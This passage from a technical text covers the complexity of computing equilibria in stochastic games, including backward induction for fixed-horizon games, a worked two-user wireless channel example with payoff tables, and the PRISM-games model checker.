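A weaker kind of equilibrium doesn't help either. In a coarse correlated equilibrium, a mediator draws a joint action at random, and no player gains by deciding beforehand to ignore the mediator. Such equilibria are easy to compute in one-shot games. But when only one player chooses at each state, there is nothing to coordinate, so finding them is as hard as finding Nash equilibria. *The Complexity of Computing Coarse Correlated Equilibria in Markov Games* (2026) proves that finding approximate stationary coarse correlated equilibria is also PPAD-complete when one player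 controls all movement between states and the others affect only the rewards.

Restricting the rewards makes turn-based games easier. Jin and colleagues give a polynomial-time algorithm for approximate equilibria when each player earns rewards at only one state, which that player controls, and those rewards all have the same sign.

When two players have opposite rewards, games still appear easier to solve if the players take turns. Lu, Xiao and Fang's *A Polynomial Algorithm for Stochastic Mean-Payoff Games* (2026) gives a polynomial-time algorithm for turn-based discounted games without chance moves, however close the discount factor γ is to 1. For simultaneous moves, Soleymani and Farina's *A Quasipolynomial Algorithm for ℓ∞ Contractions* (2026) gives an algorithm that approximates the values in quasi-polynomial time. The same algorithm solves turn-based reachability games with chance moves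 exactly.

### A fixed number of rounds

If the game ends after *n* rounds, we can solve it backwards. In the last round, each state is a one-shot game. We find an equilibrium of each and use its payoffs as the players' values for reaching that state when we solve the previous round.

When players take turns, each of these one-shot games is a single player's choice of the best action. With simultaneous moves, we have to find an equilibrium for every state and every round. Jin and colleagues set the two cases side by side:

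| Game | Simultaneous moves | Turn-based |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed number of rounds | PPAD-complete | polynomial |
| Discounted, stationary strategies | PPAD-complete | PPAD-complete |

The polynomial bound counts rounds, so a deadline of a million rounds takes a million passes.

Solving backwards also gives approximate equilibria of discounted games. With rewards between 0 and 1, we can solve the first *n* rounds and let the players do anything afterwards. A player then gains at most γⁿ by deviating. At γ = 1/2, eleven rounds are enough for ε = 0.0005. For turn-based games this takes polynomial time, although finding a *stationary* ε-equilibrium for the same ε is PPAD-hard. Unlike stationary strategies, those from the backward method may depend on the round number, so a player can act differently each time the token returns to a state.

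With simultaneous moves, we also have to choose among equilibria. Suppose two users of a wireless channel each have one message and two slots to send it. A lone transmission succeeds with probability 0.9. If both transmit, both fail but may try again. Each user's payoff is the probability that their message arrives. If both still have a message in the last slot, the payoffs are:

| Last slot | User 2 transmits | User 2 waits |
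| --- | --- | --- |
| User 1 transmits | 0, 0 | 0.9, 0 |
| User 1 waits | 0, 0.9 | 0, 0 |

There are three pure equilibria, because both transmitting is also one: neither gains by waiting alone. If we choose the one where only user 1 transmits, the first slot becomes:

| First slot | User 2 transmits | User 2 waits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| User 1 transmits | 0.9, 0 | 0.99, 0.81 |
| User 1 waits | 0.9, 0.9 | 0.9, 0 |

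This game has two pure equilibria. In each, exactly one user transmits and the payoffs add up to 1.8. If we had chosen the last-slot equilibrium where both transmit, the best total would have been 1.71, and there would also have been a randomised equilibrium that gives each user only about 0.43.

PRISM-games, an extension of the PRISM model checker, automates such calculations for games with simultaneous moves and chance. It can look for an equilibrium that maximises the total payoff. *Probabilistic Model Checking for Strategic Equilibria-based Decision Making* (2022) describes how the tool works. Users write each player as one or more modules in a programming-like language, and the tool builds the whole game state by state before solving it. It can then export or simulate the strategies it finds.

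*Multi-player Equilibria Verification for Concurrent Stochastic Games* (2020) extends this work to several coalitions of players, each with its own objective. Its algorithm requires a variant of the condition that play ends with probability 1 whatever the players do. Hide-or-run doesn't meet that condition, because play never ends if A keeps hiding and B keeps waiting.
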